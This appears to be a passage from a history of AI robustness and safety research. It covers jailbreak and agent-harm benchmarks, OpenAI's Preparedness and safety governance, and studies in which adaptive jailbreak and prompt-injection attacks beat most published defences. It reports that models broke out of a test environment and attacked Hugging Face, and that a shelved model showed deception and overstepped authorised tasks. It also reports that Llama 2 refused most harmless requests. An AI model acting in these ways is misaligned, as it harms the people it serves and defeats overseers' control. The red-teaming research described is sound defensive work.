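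RobustBench stores defended models so that other people can attack them. JailbreakBench also stores attacks, because many jailbreak papers had withheld their prompts and a public website that collected them had gone offline. Publishing jailbreaks may help people who want to misuse them, but Chao and colleagues argued that the code for most attacks was already public, that most of the harmful information could be found through search engines, and that developers could train models on the prompts. They sent their results to leading AI companies before publication.

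Chao and colleagues wanted the benchmark to support adaptive attacks, so they left the set of attacks open. They acknowledged that their own first test of defences was not adaptive, because it reused jailbreaks found against undefended models.

### Deciding whether an answer is harmful

Replacing the known label was the hardest part. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges on 300 pairs of prompts and answers. Three experts labelled 200 of the pairs and agreed about 95% of the time. The other 100 were harmless examples chosen because they resemble harmful ones.

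The phrase search matched the labels 56% of the time and HarmBench's judge 78%. OpenAI's GPT-4 reached 90.3% and Meta's Llama-3-70B reached 90.7%. The team chose Llama because anyone can download it and keep using the same version, while a company can change or withdraw a model it hosts.

HarmBench's judge had agreed with people 93% of the time on its makers' own examples. It did worse here, largely because it flagged many of the harmless examples that resembled harmful ones. A judge's accuracy therefore depends heavily on the examples it is tested on, and a single percentage is a poor guide to how it will do on new ones.

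The Llama judge wrongly flagged 11.6% of harmless answers and missed 5.5% of harmful ones. If it wrongly flagged every kind of harmless answer at the same rate, a model that refused all 100 harmful requests would seem to have failed about 12 times. The published results include several scores of exactly zero, so the judge evidently makes fewer mistakes on plain refusals than on borderline answers. With 100 requests and a true success rate of 50%, a score will typically be off by about five points by chance, so small differences between two defences could easily be due to chance.

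Attackers could also learn to fool the judge instead of the chatbot, much as the cleaning robot in the 2016 safety paper might fool the network that scored its work. JailbreakBench therefore bars entrants from using its judge to develop their methods. HarmBench provides a second judge for development, trained from a different model on half of the data, and keeps its main judge for the final test.

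A chatbot can also look safe by refusing everything. JailbreakBench checks for this with 100 harmless requests, much as the 2018 bird-or-bicycle contest did with ordinary pictures. One request is for examples of businesses that have misused charitable donations, and it is paired with a harmful request for a plan to misuse them. Llama 2, which resisted several of the attacks, refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, while Vicuna, a more vulnerable model, refused 9%. The organisers set a very generous limit, flagging an entry only if it refuses more than 90%.

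### AgentHarm

By 2024 developers were connecting language models to web browsers, email and other tools, so a jailbroken model could carry out a harmful task as well as describe one. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) built *AgentHarm*, a test for such agents. Most of the team worked at Gray Swan AI, a company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers, or at a British government body now called the AI Security Institute.

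They wrote 110 harmful tasks by hand, ten in each of 11 categories such as fraud and harassment. Each task has four versions, which vary in how much detail they give and whether they include a hint about which tool to use first, for a total of 440. The 104 tools are simulated, so they don't send real emails. The team kept 30% of the tasks private in case developers trained models on the public ones, deliberately or not.

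Each task has its own checklist. In one task, the agent has to order a forged passport, and the checklist covers whether it used the right tools, used them in the right order, wrote to the correct address and asked for the passport in its message. Only the last check needs a language model as judge. An agent that passes some of the checks gets partial credit.

HarmBench counts an attack as successful even if the model attempts the harmful task and fails, but AgentHarm gives full marks only for a completed task. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks damage a model's abilities, since a confused agent is less dangerous. They wrote a harmless counterpart for each task (reporting a lost passport to a consulate, for example) and compared the scores. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85% of the harmful tasks when asked directly, but only 17% when the request came with a standard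 jailbreak. With the jailbreak, it scored 82% on the tasks it did not refuse, the same as on the harmless ones. Mistral Large 2 refused about 1% of the harmful tasks even without a jailbreak.

### Where the benchmarks stand now

The 2024 scores are of historical interest because developers have since replaced all the leading models in those tests. The benchmarks have lasted longer. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still describes HarmBench as a standardised test and recommends it for developing attacks and defences together. Chao and colleagues had already taken about a quarter of their harmful requests from HarmBench and an earlier competition by some of the same people.

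Google's Gemini 1.5 team used JailbreakBench's requests within two months of their release. Foresight Institute's biography *Maksym Andriushchenko* lists Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Anthropic and the British institute as users of benchmarks he helped to write, but does not specify which benchmarks each one used. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites AgentHarm, though this does not show that researchers still run it. Bunzel still calls RobustBench the most widely used standard test for images.

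### People who changed subject

Andriushchenko made the clearest move from robustness to safety. During his doctorate at EPFL, which he finished in 2024, he worked on RobustBench and helped invent one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, the benchmark's standard test. In slides for a talk, he divided his career into a doctorate on robustness and generalisation, two years on safety in language models, and the "science of AI safety". In September 2025 he began leading a new AI Safety and Alignment group, according to Tübingen AI Center's *New Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen*.

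His interests have since moved well beyond jailbreaks. In *Maksym Andriushchenko*, a profile from the safety research training programme MATS, his priorities include the risks of automating AI research and new alignment methods, but not adversarial robustness. The slides end with remarks he called "a bit opinionated", including "AGI (whatever that means) is coming and we are underprepared". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most things people can. One of his open questions comes from his earlier field, where researchers can prove that a classifier resists small changes to a picture. He asked what a meaningful guarantee would look like for a language model.

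Alexander Robey also moved from adversarial robustness into AI safety. One of his first papers, from 2019, was about calculating how much a network can amplify a small change to its input, an approach that Szegedy and colleagues had suggested in 2013. His 2024 thesis at the University of Pennsylvania was on adversarially robust deep learning. He then joined Kolter at Carnegie Mellon. On his home page, he describes three of his 2025 papers as work on AI safety. He has also shown that people can jailbreak robots controlled by language models.

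Robey's best-known defence, SmoothLLM, adds random noise to prompts, much as randomised smoothing adds it to images. In JailbreakBench's first tests on Vicuna, SmoothLLM cut the success rate of one automated attack from 80% to 4%, but it cut that of a popular handwritten jailbreak only from 90% to 73%. Robey now favours using several overlapping defences, as Hendrycks does.

Tramèr and Debenedetti's work on language models is closer to computer security. Both helped build AgentDojo, another 2024 test for agents. Andriushchenko and colleagues explain that the user in AgentDojo makes a harmless request and the attacker is a third party who hides instructions in the material the agent reads, whereas in AgentHarm the user is the attacker. Debenedetti's funding for JailbreakBench came from the research arm of the Swiss defence procurement agency and Andriushchenko's came partly from Open Philanthropy,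 though neither grant shows what its recipient believes about AI risk.

Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor, also came from security, and had made adversarial examples that work on physical objects. In *Challenges for AI Safety in Adversarial Settings*, a talk at a meeting of safety researchers, Song (2023) argued that attackers always follow new technology and that safety methods have to work in their presence. Song's group had found that GPT-4 behaved better than its predecessor in ordinary use but could be more vulnerable to attack, possibly because it was better at following instructions. Song said that attacks had made tremendous progress but that there were still no effective general defences.

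### People who began with safety

Some of the best-known jailbreak researchers did not come from image robustness. Javier Rando had worked on the truthfulness of language models at New York University and was already interested in safety when starting a doctorate in September 2023 with Tramèr, a robustness specialist. Rando's main goal, according to a 2024 home page, was to make AI systems "safe for everyone". In the Future of Life Institute's *Javier Rando*, Rando wrote that controlling systems more intelligent than people could be among the hardest problems of the coming decades, and that people might gradually lose power by relying on AI too much. A later version of the home page describes Rando as a safety researcher at Anthropic.

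Xander Davies, who worked on AgentHarm, founded a student AI safety group at Harvard before leading the British institute's adversarial machine-learning team, according to OATML's *Xander Davies*. Before the 2023 attack paper, Zou had worked with Hendrycks on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, and on a study of whether agents that chase rewards behave unethically. These three started when attacking a language model was an ordinary way into safety research, so it would be misleading to count them as robustness researchers who moved into the field.

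### Gray Swan, and whether the work is safety or security

Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, Carnegie Mellon professors who co-wrote the 2023 attack paper, founded Gray Swan AI. The company's page, *Research-First AI Security*, lists only these two as co-founders. A software directory's entry, *Gray Swan AI*, also lists Zou, who gave the company as an affiliation on AgentHarm, but the company's page is the better source.

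The company sells a filter that blocks dangerous behaviour by AI models, an automated attacker for testing them, and access to the results of a permanent public contest. More than 15,000 people try to break AI models in the contest, and the company trains its products on the attacks they find. Because the attacks keep changing, the contest partly solves the problem that fixed lists such as JailbreakBench's become outdated. The company raised $40 million in May 2026. Link (2026) announced the funding in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* and wrote that 11 recent system cards cited the company's tests. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI (where Kolter is a board member) all use its products. This gives the company unusual access to new models, but it also means that the company evaluates the models of some of its own customers.

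Gray Swan describes its work as both "safety" and "security". Its *Systems online* (2024) introduced it as a "security startup" at the forefront of AI safety, and Link called it a security company that grew out of a university's safety research. Rando's later home page is headed "AI Safety and Security". The British institute had "Safety" in its name when it helped build AgentHarm and changed the word to "Security" in 2025. Andriushchenko's group still uses "safety" and "alignment".

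Whether researchers call this work security or safety seems to depend at least partly on the audience. Companies already know how to buy security, which covers stolen passwords as well as jailbreaks. Safety also covers failures with no attacker, which Gray Swan's contest would not necessarily find. But the research often fits both descriptions. In 2025 a programme set up by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, funded Kolter to study why an attack made for one model also works on others. Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program* presents this as a safety problem, but anyone selling protection against jailbreaks would want the answer for the same reason.

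## 2023 to 2026: robustness researchers in safety posts at OpenAI and Anthropic

Benchmarks such as HarmBench can show that a model is easy to misuse, but the developer decides whether to release it. Between 2023 and 2026, four researchers with a background in robustness took posts close to release decisions. Aleksander Mądry, Zico Kolter and Saachi Jain took theirs at OpenAI, and Nicholas Carlini joined Anthropic to study models before their release.

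### What the Preparedness team measured

In March 2023 Mądry was a professor at MIT, studying machine learning "from a robustness and deployability perspective", according to a biography for a congressional hearing (U.S. Congress, 2023). *Doing machine learning the right way*, a 2020 MIT News profile, described a similar aim of making models more reliable, understandable and robust. By October 2023 he was leading OpenAI's work on catastrophic risk.

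OpenAI announced a new team that month, called Preparedness, with Mądry as its leader. Its job was to test the company's most capable models, forecast what later ones would be able to do, and help protect against catastrophic misuse or loss of control. It began with four kinds of risk:

- persuasion tailored to an individual
- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- models that copy themselves and adapt without human help

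At MIT, Mądry had measured how often models fail under attack. The Preparedness team also had to find out how much harm a model could do when it worked as the user wanted, for example by writing effective malware on request.

In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, written for a US Senate forum, Mądry (2023) said the team wanted to move beyond hypothetical scenarios to measurements and predictions based on data. Forecasting mattered because safeguards take time to build, and the company wanted them ready before a model needed them.

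Twelve days later OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which set rules for acting on the results. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) describes a scorecard that rates each kind of risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after the company adds safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below, and would stop developing a model if it could not bring the risk below critical.

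Suppose testers find that a model could give an attacker serious help with malware, and rate it "high" for cybersecurity. OpenAI then trains it to refuse such requests, and the testers try again. The company may release the model if the rating falls to "medium", but may only continue developing it if the rating stays at "high".

Robustness matters most for the second rating, because a jailbreak can undo a refusal. A "medium" rating is reliable only if the testers attacked the safeguards at least as skilfully as real attackers would. The first rating has a similar weakness, since testers who fail to get working malware out of a model may have found a limit of the model or only of their own methods. The same doubt applied to the image defences of 2018.

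The four categories could also leave something out. Mądry told the senators that the team would look for "unknown unknowns", risks that nobody had yet thought to track. To find them, OpenAI ran a public contest, offering $25,000 in credits for its models to each of the ten best entries. It received hundreds of submissions, and the winning ideas included tampering with a patient's medication and choosing targets for blackmail. About 70% of entrants stressed the risk that models would make malicious people more persuasive, which was already on the team's list, so the contest may have been better at showing what people were worried about than at finding new dangers.

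In December 2023, Mądry's team had four members, including him, and he hoped to expand it to between 15 and 20. It worked on models that OpenAI was developing or about to release, while a second team dealt with existing products and a third, called superalignment, prepared for systems more capable than people. The chief executive, Sam Altman, rather than Mądry, would make the day-to-day decisions, and the board could overrule Altman. The framework also set up an internal Safety Advisory Group, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents.

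OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. Under the new version, OpenAI may not release a model that reaches "High" capability until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, the company also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs and how strong they should be. The new rule is more realistic in one way, since a safeguard makes a dangerous ability harder to use without removing it. But "sufficiently" leaves much to the judgement of the people applying the rule.

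### Mądry's reassignment

OpenAI moved Mądry to another job in July 2024, about nine months after announcing the team. The Information, which broke the news, reported in its headline that the company had removed him. OpenAI had told its staff that he would have a "bigger role within the research organization", working on reasoning. A person who had seen the announcement told The Information that the new job looked far less prominent than the old one.

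Altman called the new work a "very important research project". He said that executives Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng were taking over Preparedness as part of unifying the company's safety work, according to Kaur and Biswas's Reuters report, *OpenAI assigns new project to AI safety leader Madry in revamp*. The Information expected researcher Tejal Patwardhan to manage much of the team's work.

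CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* also used the word "removed", citing people familiar with the matter, but reported that OpenAI said Madry would still do core safety work. Less than a week after the move, a group of Democratic senators wrote to Altman to ask how the company was meeting its safety commitments.

Mądry's reassignment looked worse because OpenAI had disbanded its superalignment team in May, after the team's two leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, announced that they were leaving. Leike said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Mądry made no such complaint in these reports. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quoted a former senior employee who found the reassignment particularly alarming because Mądry had for a time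 been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all".

Accounts agree that Mądry lost control of Preparedness and went to work on reasoning, but disagree about whether this was a promotion. The evidence is thin on both sides because OpenAI had an interest in presenting the move well, and the less flattering accounts come from people whose names and positions are not public. Mądry's main work was clearly safety from October 2023 to July 2024. Whether it was afterward depends on how much of the reasoning work was about safety.

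Madry left OpenAI in May 2026. According to AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*, a short summary of a report by The Verge, he planned a new venture on the economic implications of AI. That topic concerns AI's effects on society but isn't closely related to adversarial examples or catastrophic misuse.

### Jain and the dispute over Preparedness

The Preparedness team changed leaders again after Candela and Weng. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head at a salary of $550,000, and Fortune (2025) quoted Altman saying that models were "starting to present some real challenges". He mentioned cyberattacks, biology and systems that can improve themselves, among other subjects. OpenAI then hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, according to *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

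A wider reorganisation followed in July 2026. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving, and Saachi Jain, Mądry's former doctoral student, became interim head. In a memo seen by WIRED, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose job covered both research and safety. Chen wrote that the company was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which increased the demands on safety.

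A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that a safety team has little time to fix anything if it sees a model only when it is nearly finished, and working alongside the people who train the model should help. The drawback is that one executive is now responsible for both research progress and the safety concerns that might slow it down.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. In *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, Constantin (2026) wrote that the team's work had gone to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Nobody seemed to have lost a job, but no single team could now see all the risks together. The reported change came weeks after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts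 AI models. OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining before a public share sale.

An OpenAI spokesperson denied the central claim, telling Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson added that leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". The Next Web added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Dent's (2026) Engadget article, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, relies on the Financial Times, so it does not independently confirm the story.

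Both sides agree that specialists are responsible for separate risks, and OpenAI replied that they all report to Jain. It is unclear whether they still work as one team, with common tests and time to compare results, or only share a manager. This matters for risks that span specialties, because a model that can both find security flaws and copy itself may be more dangerous than separate assessments of those abilities would indicate.

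The list of subjects had also changed since 2023. It included self-improvement but not persuasion, which had worried most of the contest's entrants. The spokesperson's reply was brief and may have been incomplete, so the omission alone does not show that OpenAI had stopped testing for persuasion.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Jain said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

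These problems concern how a model behaves, whereas the 2023 scorecard was mostly about what a model could help someone do. A model with modest abilities can still mislead its user. OpenAI gave up a planned release over the results, which is stronger evidence than any organisation chart that its safety tests can affect release decisions. It is weaker evidence of Jain's personal authority, since the person who explains a decision may not have made it.

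### Kolter and the Safety and Security Committee

In May 2024, shortly before it began training its next major model, OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee, a board committee that ranks above the company's safety staff. Several of the original members were judging their own work or their colleagues' work. According to Obsolete, they included Altman, Mądry, Weng, head of security Matt Knight, and John Schulman, who had helped write the 2016 safety agenda.

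Kolter joined the board and the committee in August 2024, about two weeks after the news of Mądry's reassignment. OpenAI (2024) gave his expertise as the reason, praising his work on models with guaranteed robustness and on automated attacks against language models. It said he would be an "invaluable technical director" for the company's governance. The committee, which still included Altman, then made recommendations on important safety and security decisions.

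Kolter later became chair and Altman left the committee, which many people saw as a step towards independence. By November 2025 the committee had four members, all on OpenAI's board, including Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the US military's Cyber Command. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, reported for the Associated Press that the committee could halt the release of a system it found unsafe.

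Kolter himself described the committee's power more mildly, saying that it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". A request from directors who oversee a company carries weight, and in practice the company may always comply. But requesting a delay is different from forbidding a release, and the difference would matter most if the company's managers disagreed with the committee.

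The committee considers much more than catastrophic risk. Kolter listed agents that might leak data after reading malicious text on the internet, the theft of a model's weights, help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the effects of chatbots on people's mental health. The first is close to his research, since someone has planted an input to make a model misbehave. Mental health is much further from it, because a chatbot can harm a distressed user over a long conversation without anyone attacking the model. OpenAI was already facing a lawsuit from the parents of a teenager who had killed himself after such conversations.

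In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware reached agreements with OpenAI that let it restructure so it could raise money more easily. The business became a public benefit corporation, formally under the control of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI promised that decisions about safety and security would put those concerns before financial ones.

Kolter would sit on the non-profit's board but not on the business's board. He would have the right to attend all of the business's board meetings and see the information it received about safety decisions. California's agreement with the company named only two people, Kolter and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

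Kolter said that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. But OpenAI had now made promises about the committee to two state governments, which made it harder to weaken the committee without anyone objecting. Because Kolter is not on the business's board, he does not share responsibility for its commercial results, but he can only observe when its directors make decisions.

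Critics have doubted how much outsiders can learn about OpenAI's safety governance, which Obsolete described as "increasingly opaque". When O'Brien asked whether the committee had ever stopped a release or required changes, Kolter declined to answer, saying that its proceedings were confidential. Confidentiality is normal for a board, and directors may speak more frankly in private, but it prevents the public from knowing whether the committee has found no problems or has found some and backed down.

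Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small AI policy organisation, was one of OpenAI's sharpest critics but thought Kolter was a good choice. He was "cautiously optimistic", especially if the committee could hire its own staff. Otherwise, he said, the commitments might "just be the words on paper". Staff matter because Kolter also directs a university department, and four directors without staff would have to rely largely on tests that the company designs and runs. Most defences against adversarial examples that were later broken had looked sound in their own designers' tests.

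Kolter's independence can also be questioned because he co-founded Gray Swan, which sells safety products to OpenAI. When OpenAI appointed him, it disclosed that he was Gray Swan's chief technical adviser. The connection gives him current knowledge of how attackers break models, but also an interest in a supplier of the company he oversees.

### Carlini's move to Anthropic

Carlini published a far more detailed explanation for changing jobs. In March 2025 he announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind after seven years to spend a year at Anthropic, where he would continue his research on adversarial machine learning. He adapted the explanation, *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), from a longer document he had sent to colleagues.

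Google Brain had been his dream job in 2018, but Google later merged it into DeepMind, and he no longer thought DeepMind's leaders supported the security and privacy research he wanted to do. He complained that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years, and that he had managed to publish only by forcing his way through "regardless of what the rules say". He believed researchers should normally publish the flaws they find in machine-learning systems, and should write papers for other scientists, without promotional language or legal hedging.

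Carlini blamed the leadership and praised his colleagues and immediate managers. He kept the details of his internal complaints private, so outsiders can't tell which papers DeepMind delayed or why. A company might legitimately withhold a description of an attack, at least until it has fixed the flaw.

As an alternative to Anthropic, he considered starting a non-profit for security research. He had several possible funders and had worked out much of the practical side. He also considered a university post, but only briefly.

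Carlini, who studies the security of large models, chose Anthropic mainly because at a company that trains them he could influence their design before release. For most of his career he had attacked defences that other people had already published. Finding a weakness earlier gives the developer a chance to remove it before anyone relies on the model.

He also thought he was better at doing technical work than at supervising it, so a company suited him better than a university or a non-profit. The decision was also easy to reverse, because if Anthropic turned out badly, he could leave after two months without much disruption to anyone else. He would feel obliged to give a non-profit or a university at least two or three years.

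Carlini himself raised the objection that he was leaving one large AI company because of its restrictions and joining another. He had spent more than twenty hours talking to people at Anthropic, from its founders to junior researchers. They told him that the company keeps its work on better models and products private but publishes safety research, because safety should not be a competitive advantage. He admitted that he had received assurances that other people might not get, and that he did not trust the company completely. His account is good evidence of what Anthropic offered a well-known researcher in 2025, but not of how freely its other employees can publish.

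He did not say he was moving because dangerous AI was close. In March 2025 he doubted that "full artificial general intelligence" would arrive within two or three years, though he said that his error bars were large and that other people's should be too. He was sure that language models would transform society but unsure how much, and thought the effect might be comparable to the internet or another industrial revolution.

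This was somewhat more open than his 2023 paper with Nasr and others, which had reported fears about advanced AI without endorsing them. By 2025 Carlini was saying that if general AI looked achievable after his first year at Anthropic, he would probably have to reconsider his plans completely. He said this while discussing the disadvantages of working at leading AI companies, so more powerful AI might have been as much a reason for him to leave as to stay.

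The planned year ended in March 2026. That year's *Position* paper still lists Carlini's affiliation as Anthropic, but affiliations can be out of date by publication, so this does not confirm that he stayed.

### Authority and expertise

The four posts differ most in how much power they carry and how much research they involve.

| Researcher | Authority over releases | Stated reason for taking the post | Use of robustness expertise |
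|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | Led tests and made recommendations; Altman decided | Described the team's aim, to measure catastrophic risk, but not a personal reason | Judging whether tests and safeguards would withstand a determined attacker |
| Kolter | Chairs a committee that can ask for delays and, by O'Brien's account, halt a release | None given; OpenAI cited his technical knowledge | Judging evidence that company staff produce |
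| Jain | Runs safety work and reports to a research executive | None given | Indirect, through earlier work on how models fail |
| Carlini | No formal power described; hoped to influence design | Influence before release, technical work and an easy exit | Direct, as he continued the same research |

The people with formal authority were mostly not the ones doing hands-on robustness research. Kolter had the most authority and was the furthest from daily testing. Carlini attacked models himself but had to persuade others to act on his findings. Mądry came closest to combining the two in his post at Preparedness, which he held for about nine months.

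As a director, Kolter can draw on his experience of running attacks to ask whether the testers designed their attack for the safeguard being tested, how long they tried, and whether anyone outside the company has repeated the result. The answers would help the committee decide how far to trust a test, but not how much danger to accept. Robustness researchers usually took the permitted size of an attack as given and measured what happened within that limit, whereas Kolter and Jain also have to help decide where such limits should be at OpenAI.

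The researchers' reasons for accepting these posts are harder to document than their employers' reasons for choosing them. OpenAI wanted Kolter for his knowledge of robustness, but that does not show how likely he thinks a catastrophe is. He told O'Brien that very few people, even in machine learning, had foreseen the "explosion of capabilities" and of risks. Carlini doubted that general AI was near when he took his post. Paul Christiano joined Kolter's committee in September 2026 with a far more specific fear of losing control of AI, so people with quite different expectations now hold related jobs.

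## Skills and attitudes that carried over

Some of what robustness researchers had learned from attacking image models also worked for language models, but several of their best tools did not. Much of what carried over was ordinary computer security, so robustness research can easily get too much credit.

### Carlini's warning to alignment researchers

In his 2024 talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini told alignment researchers to treat his own field as a cautionary tale. They had models that looked aligned in ordinary use and wanted models that were aligned in the worst case. He compared this to the problem that image researchers had worked on for ten years, which he thought was easier.

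Robustness researchers could test a defence easily, because anyone who can compute the gradient to train a network can also use it to attack the network. This surprised Carlini as a security researcher, because people have to find bugs in ordinary software one at a time.

Researchers still got the tests wrong. The defence that Carlini broke by changing one character had appeared at that year's IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. In the recording he played, the designers' own attack raised accuracy on his sample to 100%, and reversing the attack's direction cut accuracy to 5%.

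He did not name the defence, but the details match SABRE, which processes each picture before a network classifies it. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) broke four successive versions of its code by removing a function call, adding one, disabling a line during the attack and finally inserting a minus sign. SABRE's published results already contained an impossible figure of about 93% accuracy against an attacker who could change every pixel by half the full range of brightness, which is enough to turn any picture plain grey. GPT-4 spotted the problem when Carlini gave it a standard checklist and told it where to look.

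Carlini acknowledged that one broken defence proves little about a field, so he also showed how progress had slowed among the best image defences. He expected alignment researchers to have more trouble, because an automated attack needs a score that improves as it gets closer to a harmful answer. Researchers often use the probability that the answer begins with a phrase of agreement as this score, but a model that resists this attack may still be vulnerable to another.

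Adam Gleave asked whether text would be easier to defend than pictures. Carlini thought it might be, since a prompt of perhaps a thousand words gives an attacker far fewer choices than a picture made of a million continuous numbers. He was more worried about checking whether a defence worked. He could do that within two days for images, but he did not think anyone could do the same for a language model.

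Carlini's main advice was to avoid any problem that is a "strict superset" of adversarial examples, meaning one that nobody can solve without also solving adversarial examples. For example, a plan has this problem if it needs a scoring model that no input can fool. He said there were many ways to choose a different problem but did not list them.

FAR.AI had applied a similar test to alignment proposals a year earlier. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* rates how able and how motivated a main model would be to exploit a second model that helps align it. It rates the overall risk as high for debate between models and for learning from human feedback, and as low to medium for imitating human examples. The ratings are subjective, but they are a good example of adversarial thinking affecting the choice of an alignment method as well as how people test it.

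Carlini's case for using an attacker to estimate the worst case rests on a simple inequality. If p(x) is the probability that a model deceives its user when given input x, then

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[p(x)\right]\ \le\ \max_x\, p(x)$$

If a perfect attacker failed, the model would also be safe in ordinary use, because the average risk cannot exceed the worst case. But a real attacker may fail only because the attack was poor, as happened when SABRE's designers tested their own defence.

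### Tools that stopped working

Carlini, Javier Rando, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr set out these worries in detail in a 2025 position paper, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. They warned that another decade of work might produce no meaningful progress. They examined six areas, including jailbreaks, planted training data and "unlearning" (removing knowledge from a trained model).

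Researchers first lost the small-perturbation limit, which had given them an easy way to compare defences. An attacker who has a model's weights can now retrain the model as well as choose its input. It can even be unclear what counts as a successful attack. For example, a model that repeats harmful text the user just typed has produced harmful text without giving the user any new information.

Unlearning similarly lost its precise definition. It once meant making a model indistinguishable from one that had never seen a particular training example. Developers now want to remove whole subjects, such as biological weapons, while keeping the rest of biology, and nobody has an exact test for that.

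Gradient attacks on images had consistently beaten manual attacks, but on text, human experts still found the strongest jailbreaks in early 2025. Robustness certificates did not carry over either. The guarantee that Cohen and colleagues proved applies only when the attacker's changes are limited and the correct answer is known, and neither condition holds for jailbreaks. Rando and colleagues count random changes to the input, as in Robey's SmoothLLM, among the field's improvised defences.

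Language-model judges made evaluation harder, since a defence could use the same judge as a filter and block everything it flags. That defence would get a perfect score while letting through every harmful answer the judge misses. Companies also update their models without saying so, which makes experiments hard to repeat.

One objection is that the problems look harder only because researchers have finally turned to real ones. This objection has considerable merit, since Gilmer and colleagues had asked researchers to study realistic attackers in 2018. Rando and colleagues replied that a paper should state whether it studies a real danger or a scientific question. An attack on a vaguely defined target can be worth publishing if the danger is clear, but scientific progress needs narrow problems where researchers can measure improvement.

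### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

The practice of tailoring attacks to each defense carried over better than any particular attack method. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested language model defenses this way, as the studies of 2018 and 2020 had done for image models. Fourteen researchers took part, including Tramèr and people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

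They chose twelve published defences, some meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that a model reads. The defences relied on extra instructions to the model, further training, separate filters or hidden checks. For each one, the team picked the kind of attack most likely to succeed, adapted it and gave it ample computing power. They also held a contest with more than 500 participants.

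The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the designers of most had reported success rates near zero. The team checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not merely exploited flaws in the scoring. It had chosen defences that covered a range of ideas and tested them on different tasks, so the success rates can't be used to rank the defences.

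Nasr and colleagues thought testing had become worse than it was in the field a decade earlier. Many designers had tried their defences only on fixed lists of old attacks, or had run a standard attack without adapting it. Even researchers with a background in robustness could produce defences that failed. Andy Zou and others developed Circuit Breakers, one of the twelve defences, which uses the kind of internal signal that Hendrycks had favoured. The new attack succeeded against it on every HarmBench request that Nasr's team tried.

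The distinction between fixed and adaptive attacks still matters for newer models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) covers 7,826 harmful aims and four families of automated attack. The two models blocked nearly all the attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way, and most of the attacks that succeeded adapted to the model's replies, so a test using only fixed attacks would have made both models look almost perfect.

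People may no longer be the best attackers in every setting. In the 2025 study, human contestants collectively succeeded every time on a selected set of tasks, compared with 69% for an automated search. But OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that a model trained to attack other models found successful prompt injections in 84% of the scenarios in one test, compared with 13% for people. The two tests had different targets and rules, but the second result weakens Carlini's 2024 worry that nobody could automate this work. Prompt injection is well suited to automation, though, because a computer can check whether an agent sent a file more easily than it can judge whether an answer is dangerous.

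### Letting outsiders try

Robustness researchers learned to distrust a defence until people other than its designers had tried to break it. The clearest evidence that this helps comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes classifiers, separate models that check what users ask and what the chatbot answers. Anthropic wrote rules for allowed and forbidden content, used its model Claude to generate examples of both, and trained the classifiers on them. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them.

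Anthropic also invited people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a whole set of forbidden questions. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a revised system that went through a further round of attacks.

| Test | Effort | Universal jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, bounty for invited attackers | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | None |
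| Public demonstration, February 2025 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | One |
| Second generation | 198,000 attempts, over 1,700 hours | None |

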